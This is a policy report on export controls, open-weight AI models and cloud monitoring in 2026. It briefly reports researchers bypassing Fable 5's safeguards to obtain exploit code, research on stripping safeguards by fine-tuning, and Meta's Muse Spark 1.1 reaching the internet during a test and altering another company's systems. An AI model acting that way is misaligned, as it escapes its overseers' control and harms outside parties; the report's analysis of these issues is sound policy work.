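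The older restrictions on chips for China continued throughout. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the Bureau issued guidance in May 2026 reminding exporters that companies headquartered in China need a licence even for chips delivered to a subsidiary elsewhere. The November rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there might pass them on. It also restricted data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to large numbers of chips. A Brazilian company can still download the weights for Kimi K3, but getting a server to run them is now harder than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule.

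### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government used export controls against a particular AI model in June 2026, and the episode shows that a hosted model is much easier to stop than a downloaded one.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

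On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could access either of two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

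The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access. One provision in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from all countries.

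Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology. Someone who sends a prompt gets back an answer and never sees the weights. The government could reply that users can train a copycat model on enough answers, but the essay points out that export law doesn't treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release. It accepts that giving someone the weights probably is a release. The law therefore covers sharing weights more clearly than it covers giving access to a model, but it exempts weights once they are public.

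The directive lasted less than three weeks. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. On 26 June a second letter let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. The model had been offline for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers regained access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also committed to giving the government earlier access to future models and more information about misuse.

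The directive had an effect within hours and led to a fix that applied to every user. Neither would have been possible with open weights. If an American company had published a model's weights on 9 June and received the same letter three days later, it could not have installed a new filter on other people's servers, and people who already had copies could have kept sharing them, because published weights are exempt from export controls.

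According to Anthropic, an open model could already do what had worried the government. When the company repeated the tests in Amazon's report, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result. If the result is right, the directive took away a model with filters and monitoring while leaving foreigners free to get the same help from a model with neither. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) similarly argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while others offered comparable capabilities.

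But the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so a control on Mythos 5 could still have denied foreign attackers capabilities they couldn't get from a model they could download.

### Can controls still work somewhere else?

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, though only at the right chokepoints.

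Export controls seem most promising before publication, when only the developer has the weights and a licence requirement can bind it. Even then, they can only delay the spread of the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the Diffusion Rule in similar terms, hoping it would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread. If open models are four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, defenders have roughly that long to use the best closed model to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can download something similar. That delay is useful, though a hospital that takes a year to update its software won't benefit much.

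Export controls could plausibly also target large shipments of chips. This can slow a developer that wants to train the next open model, or a company that wants to serve one to millions of people, but it does much less to restrict a single user with one server.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think that denying rivals access to AI is a mistake. They argue that three years of chip controls failed to leave China lastingly behind and may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. They report that Chinese open models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

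This is good evidence that Chinese models are popular, but weaker evidence that the controls failed. Nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited American chips. Requests through OpenRouter also go to hosted models, so they don't measure self-hosting. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that the controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead, and proposes combining narrower restrictions with more domestic investment.

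Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing about the June directive's effect on foreign customers. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised it as a model without borders. They call this a response to the directive. The model must have been nearly finished already, but the advertising makes sense, because a foreign company that has suddenly lost its AI provider has a good reason to keep a model on its own server, where a US directive can't cut off access and no provider can see what the model is used for.

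To stop weights from becoming public, a government needs power over the developer. China's government has that power over the developers of most of the strongest open models, and it has drafted its own controls on weights.

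## What does a decision to withhold or release weights control?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private controls who can use the model, but the public can run a comparable model once someone else publishes one. Recent estimates put that delay at three to seven months. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up this control, and regulators do not gain it.

### One decision for everyone

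Before release, the developer can decide for all future users. It can test the model for longer, offer it only as a hosted service, or shelve it. Open-weight models come with "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), and after release everyone who has a copy decides what to do with it.

Released weights can be copied quickly. A home connection running at one gigabit per second can download a 15 GB model in two minutes and Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights in about three and a half hours. A developer may well need longer than that just to confirm that a reported problem is real.

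A developer that withholds weights can still release them later, which is a good reason to wait when the risks are unclear. But waiting means that researchers and small companies have to do without the model or pay for a hosted one.

One cautious developer isn't enough, however. Suppose five developers reach the same dangerous capability at about the same time, and each has an 80% chance of withholding its weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all five withhold is

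0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. Real developers watch each other and often answer to the same government, so the odds may be better than this. But a single release is enough to make the capability public, and when Özcan and colleagues looked for a common industry standard on what is safe to release, they found none. One company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

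### Can safeguards survive release?

People who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks during training so that the model would learn to withstand them. They reported that its safeguards held through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while ordinary ones failed after a few. Qi and colleagues retested the method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that fairly small changes to the test could make the safeguards fail. They warned that such defences easily look stronger than they are.

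A more promising approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times more than earlier methods could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

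Three hundred million tokens is a lot of text on a narrow subject, and collecting it may be the hardest part of such an attack. Training on it takes little computation, about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the usual approximation, or roughly 20 minutes on an eight-B300 server. Filtering training data also suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on pathogens, while the skills needed to find a software flaw are much the same as those needed to write good software.

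These measures do not make a published model safe in the way a monitored one can be, but they could make misuse harder for people with little skill. They are also among the few developer safeguards that remain in the downloaded file.

### How long does withholding last?

Three estimates from the second half of 2026 suggest how long a closed model stays ahead. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the gap from the scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis gives models across many benchmarks. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

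The other two estimates cover only cyber capabilities. The research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate was four to seven months.

The gap used to be wider. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In the recent figures, open models appear to have caught up less in hacking than in general ability, though differences between the tests could explain some of this.

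These estimates understate the delay in two ways. Raschka compares open models with closed ones that the public can already use, which leaves out any months a developer spends testing a model before launch. The best open models also need a server, so someone with a single gaming card has to wait longer, until a much smaller model reaches the same level.

Withholding weights also doesn't keep a model's abilities entirely private. A competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that large-scale distillation lets Chinese companies get within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need. If he is right, a developer that wants to keep its lead must watch for customers who are copying the model, as well as protect the weights.

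### Kimi K3 and the debate in Washington

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. It could have kept them private until then, and most of the American debate about the model took place during those eleven days.

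Officials in Washington had several options, but none let them control the release itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) mentions a report that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List in 2025. Americans need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on that list, and SiliconANGLE says listing the labs would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without one. On about 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese labs that publish their weights. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, then accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3.

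The industry reacted quickly with an open letter against restrictions, which 77 organisations signed on 24 July, by the count of the news site PPC Land. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the effort, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as both wary of open models. The copy of the letter that Microsoft hosts, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 names.

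The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models of comparable ability. They also think that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that more people will find and fix problems in a model they can inspect.

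Anthropic was the only leading American lab that declined to sign. In a statement on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, because these are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted the government to keep powerful chips from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

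Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about defence. The signatories' argument works fairly well for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it, but he worries about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even if everything went well. Giving both sides the same model would then mostly help the attacker.

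Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this criticism by exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, but it doesn't help a small company whose model is capable enough to need the tests.

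In early August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from American companies were exempt from the Trump administration's voluntary safety review for new frontier models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understood the exemption to cover Chinese models too. It is hard to be sure because the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

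Under the exemption, the models that a developer can't fix after release go unreviewed. MacCarthy gives the example of two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost a month after it had started selling access to the model. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, so that version would be exempt from the review.

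The threats from Washington did not stop Moonshot either. It published Kimi K3 and then Kimi K3.1 Pro, which topped Raschka's open-weight ranking in December.

### Beijing's draft export controls

China's government, which does have power over Moonshot, was having a similar debate. In July its commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

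Beijing nevertheless allowed the releases to continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in publishing models like Kimi K3. He doubts that officials worry much about dissidents using AI, because the state already monitors how people in China get online and communicate. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are more likely to change their minds. Open release also benefits China by attracting investors, talent and goodwill, and by letting a company with few chips rely on other people's hardware for inference.

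The government published draft controls on 16 October. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the criteria from the draft's annex. A model would need a licence if it met any one of these:

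- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations when the company exports it

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the second criterion even if Moonshot trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the draft doesn't apply to technology that is already public, so it doesn't cover Kimi K3. A new model of the same size would need a licence before Moonshot could publish the weights. The American AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, exempted published weights.

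The licence may be little more than a formality. In the interview *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, so they could basically file the paperwork and go ahead. Selling access to a model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not need an export licence. According to Token Runner, putting a lightweight version on customers' own devices abroad would not need one either, but installing a restricted model on a server abroad would.

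The controls on specific abilities are stricter. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. General-purpose models can increasingly do both. Officials could block a release by applying these controls to such models, but the promise of automatic licences suggests they don't currently intend to.

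Companies already have to register with the ministry before they export anything on the draft list, stating who will receive the technology, where it is going and what it is for. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to an account affiliated with state television cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November. The registration duty applies until the final rules replace it, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

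CNAS sees the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights. For now the shift is mostly procedural. The Chinese government learns about each major release in advance and has a legal means of blocking it, which gives it more control than the US government has over American open models.

### Would restrictions only move users to other countries' models?

The letter's signatories warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. Some evidence suggests that customers and developers respond this way. Besides Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 after the June directive against Anthropic, the law and security site Lawfare cites an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a model that the Japanese company Sakana promoted as free of export-control risk. These announcements show what appeals to customers after a government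 cuts off a service, but not how many users switched.

Restricting American open models would probably also move some users to Chinese ones, since most of the strongest open models are already Chinese. Another Lawfare essay compares these models to the cheap telecoms equipment Chinese companies once supplied abroad, and warns that countries could become just as dependent on them. For this reason, Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models. These would give users an alternative, but the dangerous models would still be available.

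The displacement argument is strong for ordinary uses and weaker for dangerous ones. If an American developer withholds a model that can do something no open model can, users cannot get that ability elsewhere until a competitor catches up, which takes months by the estimates above. The argument is strongest when a foreign model of equal ability is already public.

It would also be much weaker if both countries restricted the same models. MacCarthy favours cooperation with China on a narrow set of shared dangers, such as biological weapons, and would make access to the American market depend on passing safety tests. Amodei also thinks that China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons out of self-interest. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. That is still far from an agreement on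 which models nobody may publish.

### Who can still stop a copy?

Once weights are public, a government can pressure the companies that store, host or use them. MacCarthy argues that this would do more than critics expect, because most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares a ban to gun control, which many governments consider worthwhile even though some criminals still get guns. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would mostly stop law-abiding Americans.

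Both are partly right. Removing a model from Hugging Face would put off casual users and make it harder to find an unaltered copy. It would do little to stop someone determined, because people can share files directly. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone posted them on a file-sharing network about a week later. All four companies MacCarthy mentions signed the July letter, so they would probably fight such a ban.

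A ban on importing models would apply directly to the person downloading them. Just Security describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have prohibited importing any model from China, including open ones. Enforcing such a ban against individuals would require someone to notice the download, and the ban would not apply to people who already had the file.

Licence terms formally apply to people who have the weights, but a developer can enforce them only against users it can find and sue. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta's open models were allegedly used in Chinese military work, which the licence prohibited. Terms aimed at companies that host a model on a large scale, like those in Kimi K3's licence, are easier to enforce because such companies advertise their services. These terms mostly protect the developer's revenue and do not affect private servers.

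Governments can also refuse to buy or use particular models. This binds agencies and perhaps their contractors, and it may make other companies cautious. It doesn't restrict what anyone runs privately.

Staged release lets a developer see how people misuse a model before anyone else has the weights. The developer can first offer the model as a hosted service and publish the weights later. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it published four increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over nine months. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer must show that a model is safe enough before opening it further. The eleven days between Moonshot's announcement and publication were too short for much of this, but a few months of hosted use might have revealed a problem like Muse Spark's while Moonshot could still act on it.

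| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on someone who already has the file |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding or staged release | the developer | none |
| China's draft controls | Chinese exporters | none |
| Removal from download sites | the sites | none, though sharing the file gets harder |
| Ban or liability for hosts | companies that serve models or rent out chips | may stop them from using rented chips |
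| Licence terms | everyone who uses the weights | little, unless the user is a visible business |
| Government purchasing ban | agencies and perhaps contractors | none outside government work |

Only the rule for hosts would regularly affect someone who has the weights, and only if they rent the hardware. If Congress made American hosts liable for harm done with a dangerous model, the hosts could easily remove it from the services they run themselves. They would find it harder to stop a customer who rents a bare machine and copies the weights onto it, because they may not know which model is running.

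## Can cloud companies know which models their customers run?

A cloud company usually knows who pays for a machine and how much they use it, but not which model runs on it. Customers who rent a whole machine install their own software, and the company would have to inspect the machine to identify that software. American rules on rented chips depend on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it gets, and they don't require such an inspection.

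### What the host can see

Suppose a customer rents an eight-B300 server for a weekend to run Kimi K3. The cloud company has the customer's account, payment details and the IP addresses they log in from. It also counts the hours for billing, in this case 384 chip-hours (eight chips for 48 hours). How well it knows who the customer is depends on what it checked, because a prepaid card and a new email address prove very little.

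The company can also measure how much electricity the server draws and how much data goes in and out. It learns the most at the start, when the customer copies the weights onto the server. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 TB takes about 21 minutes at ten gigabits per second. If the weights come from Hugging Face, the company can usually see that, although encryption hides the file's name. Few published models are that large, so the company could make a good guess from the size. A customer who expects this can instead copy the weights from a private storage account or use a compressed version of a different size.

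Once the model is running, network traffic reveals much less. A million tokens of English text take up roughly 4 MB, about the size of one photo, and encryption normally hides the content from anyone watching the network.

Some misuse is still visible from outside. If the customer's software attacks other computers or sends spam, the victims can trace it to the cloud company's addresses and complain. The company can then close the account without learning which model the customer ran. This doesn't help when someone asks a model about pathogens, because that sends no harmful traffic to other computers.

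Whether the company could look inside depends on the type of rental:

| What the customer rents | Who controls the operating system | What the host could see if it looked |
|---|---|---|
| Container, an isolated set of programs on the host's machine | the host | running programs and files, and with some effort prompts and answers |
| Virtual machine, a simulated computer | the customer, on top of the host's control software | the contents of memory, and of any unencrypted disk |
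| Bare-metal server | the customer | little, without interrupting the machine or tampering with it |
| Confidential virtual machine | the customer, in memory that the host can't read | usage, power and traffic |

Cloud companies can read their customers' memory, but one that did so routinely would soon lose those customers, because businesses put trade secrets and patient records on rented machines.

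A less intrusive option is to search disks for known weight files. The company could compute a short digital fingerprint of each large file and compare it with a list of known fingerprints. This would catch people who download a model and leave it unchanged. But an ordinary fingerprint changes completely when a single bit of the file does, so fine-tuning the model, quantizing it or encrypting the disk would defeat the search.

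### Can power and traffic reveal the workload?

A host can also try to infer what kind of work a machine is doing from measurements such as power, memory use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. Researchers call this workload classification, and it is most likely to work on large training runs.

During training, the chips repeat the same cycle many thousands of times. They process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the weights, and exchange the results. This produces a regular rhythm in power use and heavy traffic between servers. The developer also periodically saves a copy of the weights, which sends a large burst of data to storage.

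Inference is usually less regular because it follows demand. A public chatbot, for example, is busier by day than at night. The chips' activity also varies within each request. They do a lot of arithmetic while they process the prompt, then produce the answer token by token and spend much of the time waiting for data from memory.

These signals are less reliable on the small machines that matter for self-hosting. Fine-tuning a model on one server creates no training traffic between servers. Using a model to summarise a million documents overnight may keep the chips as steadily busy as training would. A customer can also disguise the pattern by running meaningless extra work.

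Even with a perfect classifier of this kind, the host would learn only that the customer is running some model. The model's size and architecture might narrow down the candidates. But a copy of Kimi K3 without its safety training does the same sequence of operations as the original with slightly different numbers, so the power readings would look nearly the same. The host also couldn't tell from the readings whether the user is translating a contract or writing malware.

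False alarms would be another problem. Suppose a host had a classifier that caught 95% of dangerous rentals and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 rentals were dangerous, it would flag 95 of them along with 4,995 harmless ones. Only about one in 54 flagged rentals would be dangerous. That might be acceptable if the host only asked flagged customers a polite question, but not if it cut them off.

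### What confidential computing hides

A host can read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine because the host's control software runs underneath it. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host can't obtain. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the H100 have a corresponding mode that blocks the host from accessing GPU memory and encrypts data sent to the GPU.

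Before sending anything sensitive, the customer asks the hardware for an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. The customer's own computer checks the signature and only then releases the key that unlocks the weights inside the protected area. The cloud company handles only an encrypted file. It can still bill for the chips and measure their power and traffic, but it would find nothing useful by searching the memory or disk.

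Criminals could use confidential computing, but it also has legitimate uses. A hospital can process patient records on rented chips without having to trust the cloud company, and the developer of a closed model can run it in someone else's data centre with less risk of theft. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to keep them secure, so banning confidential computing in order to inspect what runs on rented machines would undermine that goal.

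In principle, the same kind of attestation could also prove to regulators which model is running. This would require either the customer's cooperation or a chip that won't work without attestation.

### How rented chips came under export law

For most of the past two decades, American export law let foreigners rent chips that they couldn't buy. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reaffirmed this in 2014. So when the Bureau began restricting chip sales to China in 2022, a Chinese company could still use the same chips through a data centre in Malaysia.

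In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. If a foreigner rented a server to run a finished model, the company would have had to verify their identity but not report what they ran.

The proposal was not yet a final rule in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on training. The identity checks were based on a separate order from the end of Trump's first term. The later rules used export licences for chips instead.

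In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a customer check to licences for exporting NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. Officials would consider these exports case by case, where they had previously presumed denial. The exporter must describe how the buyer will check its own customers, so that military and intelligence users can't rent the chips, and must list any intended remote customers from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries.

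The buyer also has to limit rented access, and the rule mentions "AI model training and inference." But the buyer only has to screen people, and the conditions don't restrict which downloaded model a customer runs after passing the screening.

One condition bars the buyer and its customers from passing on weights trained on the exported chips to anyone the licence application didn't disclose, unless the Bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could then download them. The rule does not explicitly cover open release, and the Bureau would struggle to enforce this reading against a developer in China. In any case, the condition would not affect someone who only runs a downloaded model on those chips.

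### The November rule, counted in chips

The largest change came on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that removed model weights from the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Under an executive order, the US government now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

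The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts. Export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. The rule does not treat renting itself as an export.

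Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the export-control measure of chip performance. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An ordinary self-hosted model is nowhere near that:

| Chips rented by one Chinese company | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, enough for a model of a trillion parameters at 4 bits | 126,000 | 1% |
| 32 H100s, enough for Kimi K3 | 506,000 | 4% |
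| 760 H100s | 12 million | 100% |
| 20,000 H100s, enough for a large training run | 316 million | about 2,600% |

A Chinese company could rent enough H100s to run 23 copies of Kimi K3 before its host needed a licence. The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists "training or running" advanced models among the Bureau's concerns, but running one takes so few chips that only large services reach the licensing limit. That limit is still less than half the number of chips the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive each year without a licence.

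It is not entirely clear whose computing counts towards the threshold. Wiley applies it to the computing power that a data centre provides to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" in the plural. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, they use 1.58 million TPP each and 15.8 million together. The host needs a licence only if their computing is added together. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and how computing is counted towards it.

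An operator also can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer between two of its buildings, because the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as one system. This makes sense for training, where chips have to exchange results constantly, but it leaves a gap for inference. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a company could run 30 copies by renting 32 chips, or 4% of the threshold, from each of 30 unrelated hosts.

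The rule also applies to data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they face restrictions on future exports. American-headquartered companies are exempt from the separate licence requirement for shipping chips to Singapore and four other countries if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

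The rule doesn't depend on which model the customer runs. A Chinese retailer running a harmless translation model on 800 rented H100s triggers it, while a German company running a model with its safeguards removed on the same chips does not. The only exception based on the workload is for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A host that relies on this exception has to know something about what its customer is running, and on a bare-metal server it will often have to take the customer's word for it.

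The rule has apparently already affected large customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their NVIDIA chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. But it also points out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because the chips stay in the country and so are not exported.

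Congress could close that gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau direct power over remote access. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The case for checking customers

Even if a cloud company can't identify the model a customer runs, it can still usefully check who the customer is. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government should require providers of computing power to check customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check theirs to prevent money laundering. Heim and colleagues later described four jobs that cloud companies could do for a regulator: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Ansari (2026) summarises both arguments in *Beyond Training* and thinks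 they also apply to inference, because the same companies rent out chips for training and inference.

A cloud company can record who rented eight B300s without knowing that the customer ran Kimi K3 on them. It can't verify a customer's claim to be running a harmless model unless it can inspect what is running on the server. But it can cut off a customer whom a court or regulator names. If it has verified its customers' names, police who trace an attack to a rented server also have someone to question, and would-be attackers who know this may decide not to rent.

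Egan and Heim were also concerned with AI development, which usually involves a large customer and a job lasting weeks. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how to adapt the checks to inference, where requests are small, numerous and often come from automated programs. Renting a whole server is easier to check than a stream of single prompts, because there is one customer, one contract and a bill of about $4,200 for the weekend. A cloud company could easily check that customer's identification. Asking every such customer to explain and prove what they run would take far more work, and most of the answers would come from companies doing ordinary business.

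### Resellers, strangers' computers and foreign hosts

Identity checks get harder when several companies stand between the machine and the user. A cloud company may rent 1,000 chips to a reseller, which rents them out eight at a time. The cloud company knows only the reseller, and the reseller may know its customers only by email address. The November rule covers indirect access and requires hosts to look into who owns or controls their customers, so identifying the reseller by name isn't enough. But one careless company in the chain can still make the checks unreliable.

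Peer-to-peer marketplaces such as Vast.ai let people and small businesses rent out their own GPUs, including gaming cards, to strangers. The marketplace has the customer's account and handles the payment, while the host has the machine. The host may not know who the customer is, but often could look inside the customer's software because it runs in a container on the host's machine. Hosts would also make poor inspectors, because the same access would let them steal the customer's data.

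A customer-check rule could still work here if it applied to the marketplace rather than to each host. Regulators already take this approach with payment platforms, which must identify their users even though the users trade with each other. The rule would not cover two acquaintances who arrange a rental privately, or a marketplace that takes anonymous payments and is based in a country without such a rule.

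The same problem arises with foreign clouds. American export law can apply to American-designed chips abroad, so the November rule has a long reach, but an identity rule for American cloud companies would cover only those companies' customers. Anyone unwilling to identify themselves could rent from a foreign company over the internet. Some foreign clouds are beyond American reach in practice. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

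Checking what people run also intrudes on their privacy much more than checking who they are. Ansari cites work by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy obstacles to compute governance, and argues that these obstacles are greater for inference than for training. A record of a training run shows that a company built a model, while a record of prompts can show a person's illness, a lawyer's case or a journalist's source. In the United States, constitutional protection for records held by cloud companies may also limit what the government can demand.

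### Tools that need a cooperative host

Ansari's survey indicates how far the technology has come where a provider is willing to help. He lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and rates how ready each one is on a four-point scale, using evidence from four commercial vendors. Fifteen get the best rating, which means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production, but not that a regulator could rely on it.

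The ratings are one researcher's judgement. As a partial check, a second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two. The weighted agreement score is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It falls to 0.53 on a stricter measure that gives no credit for near misses.

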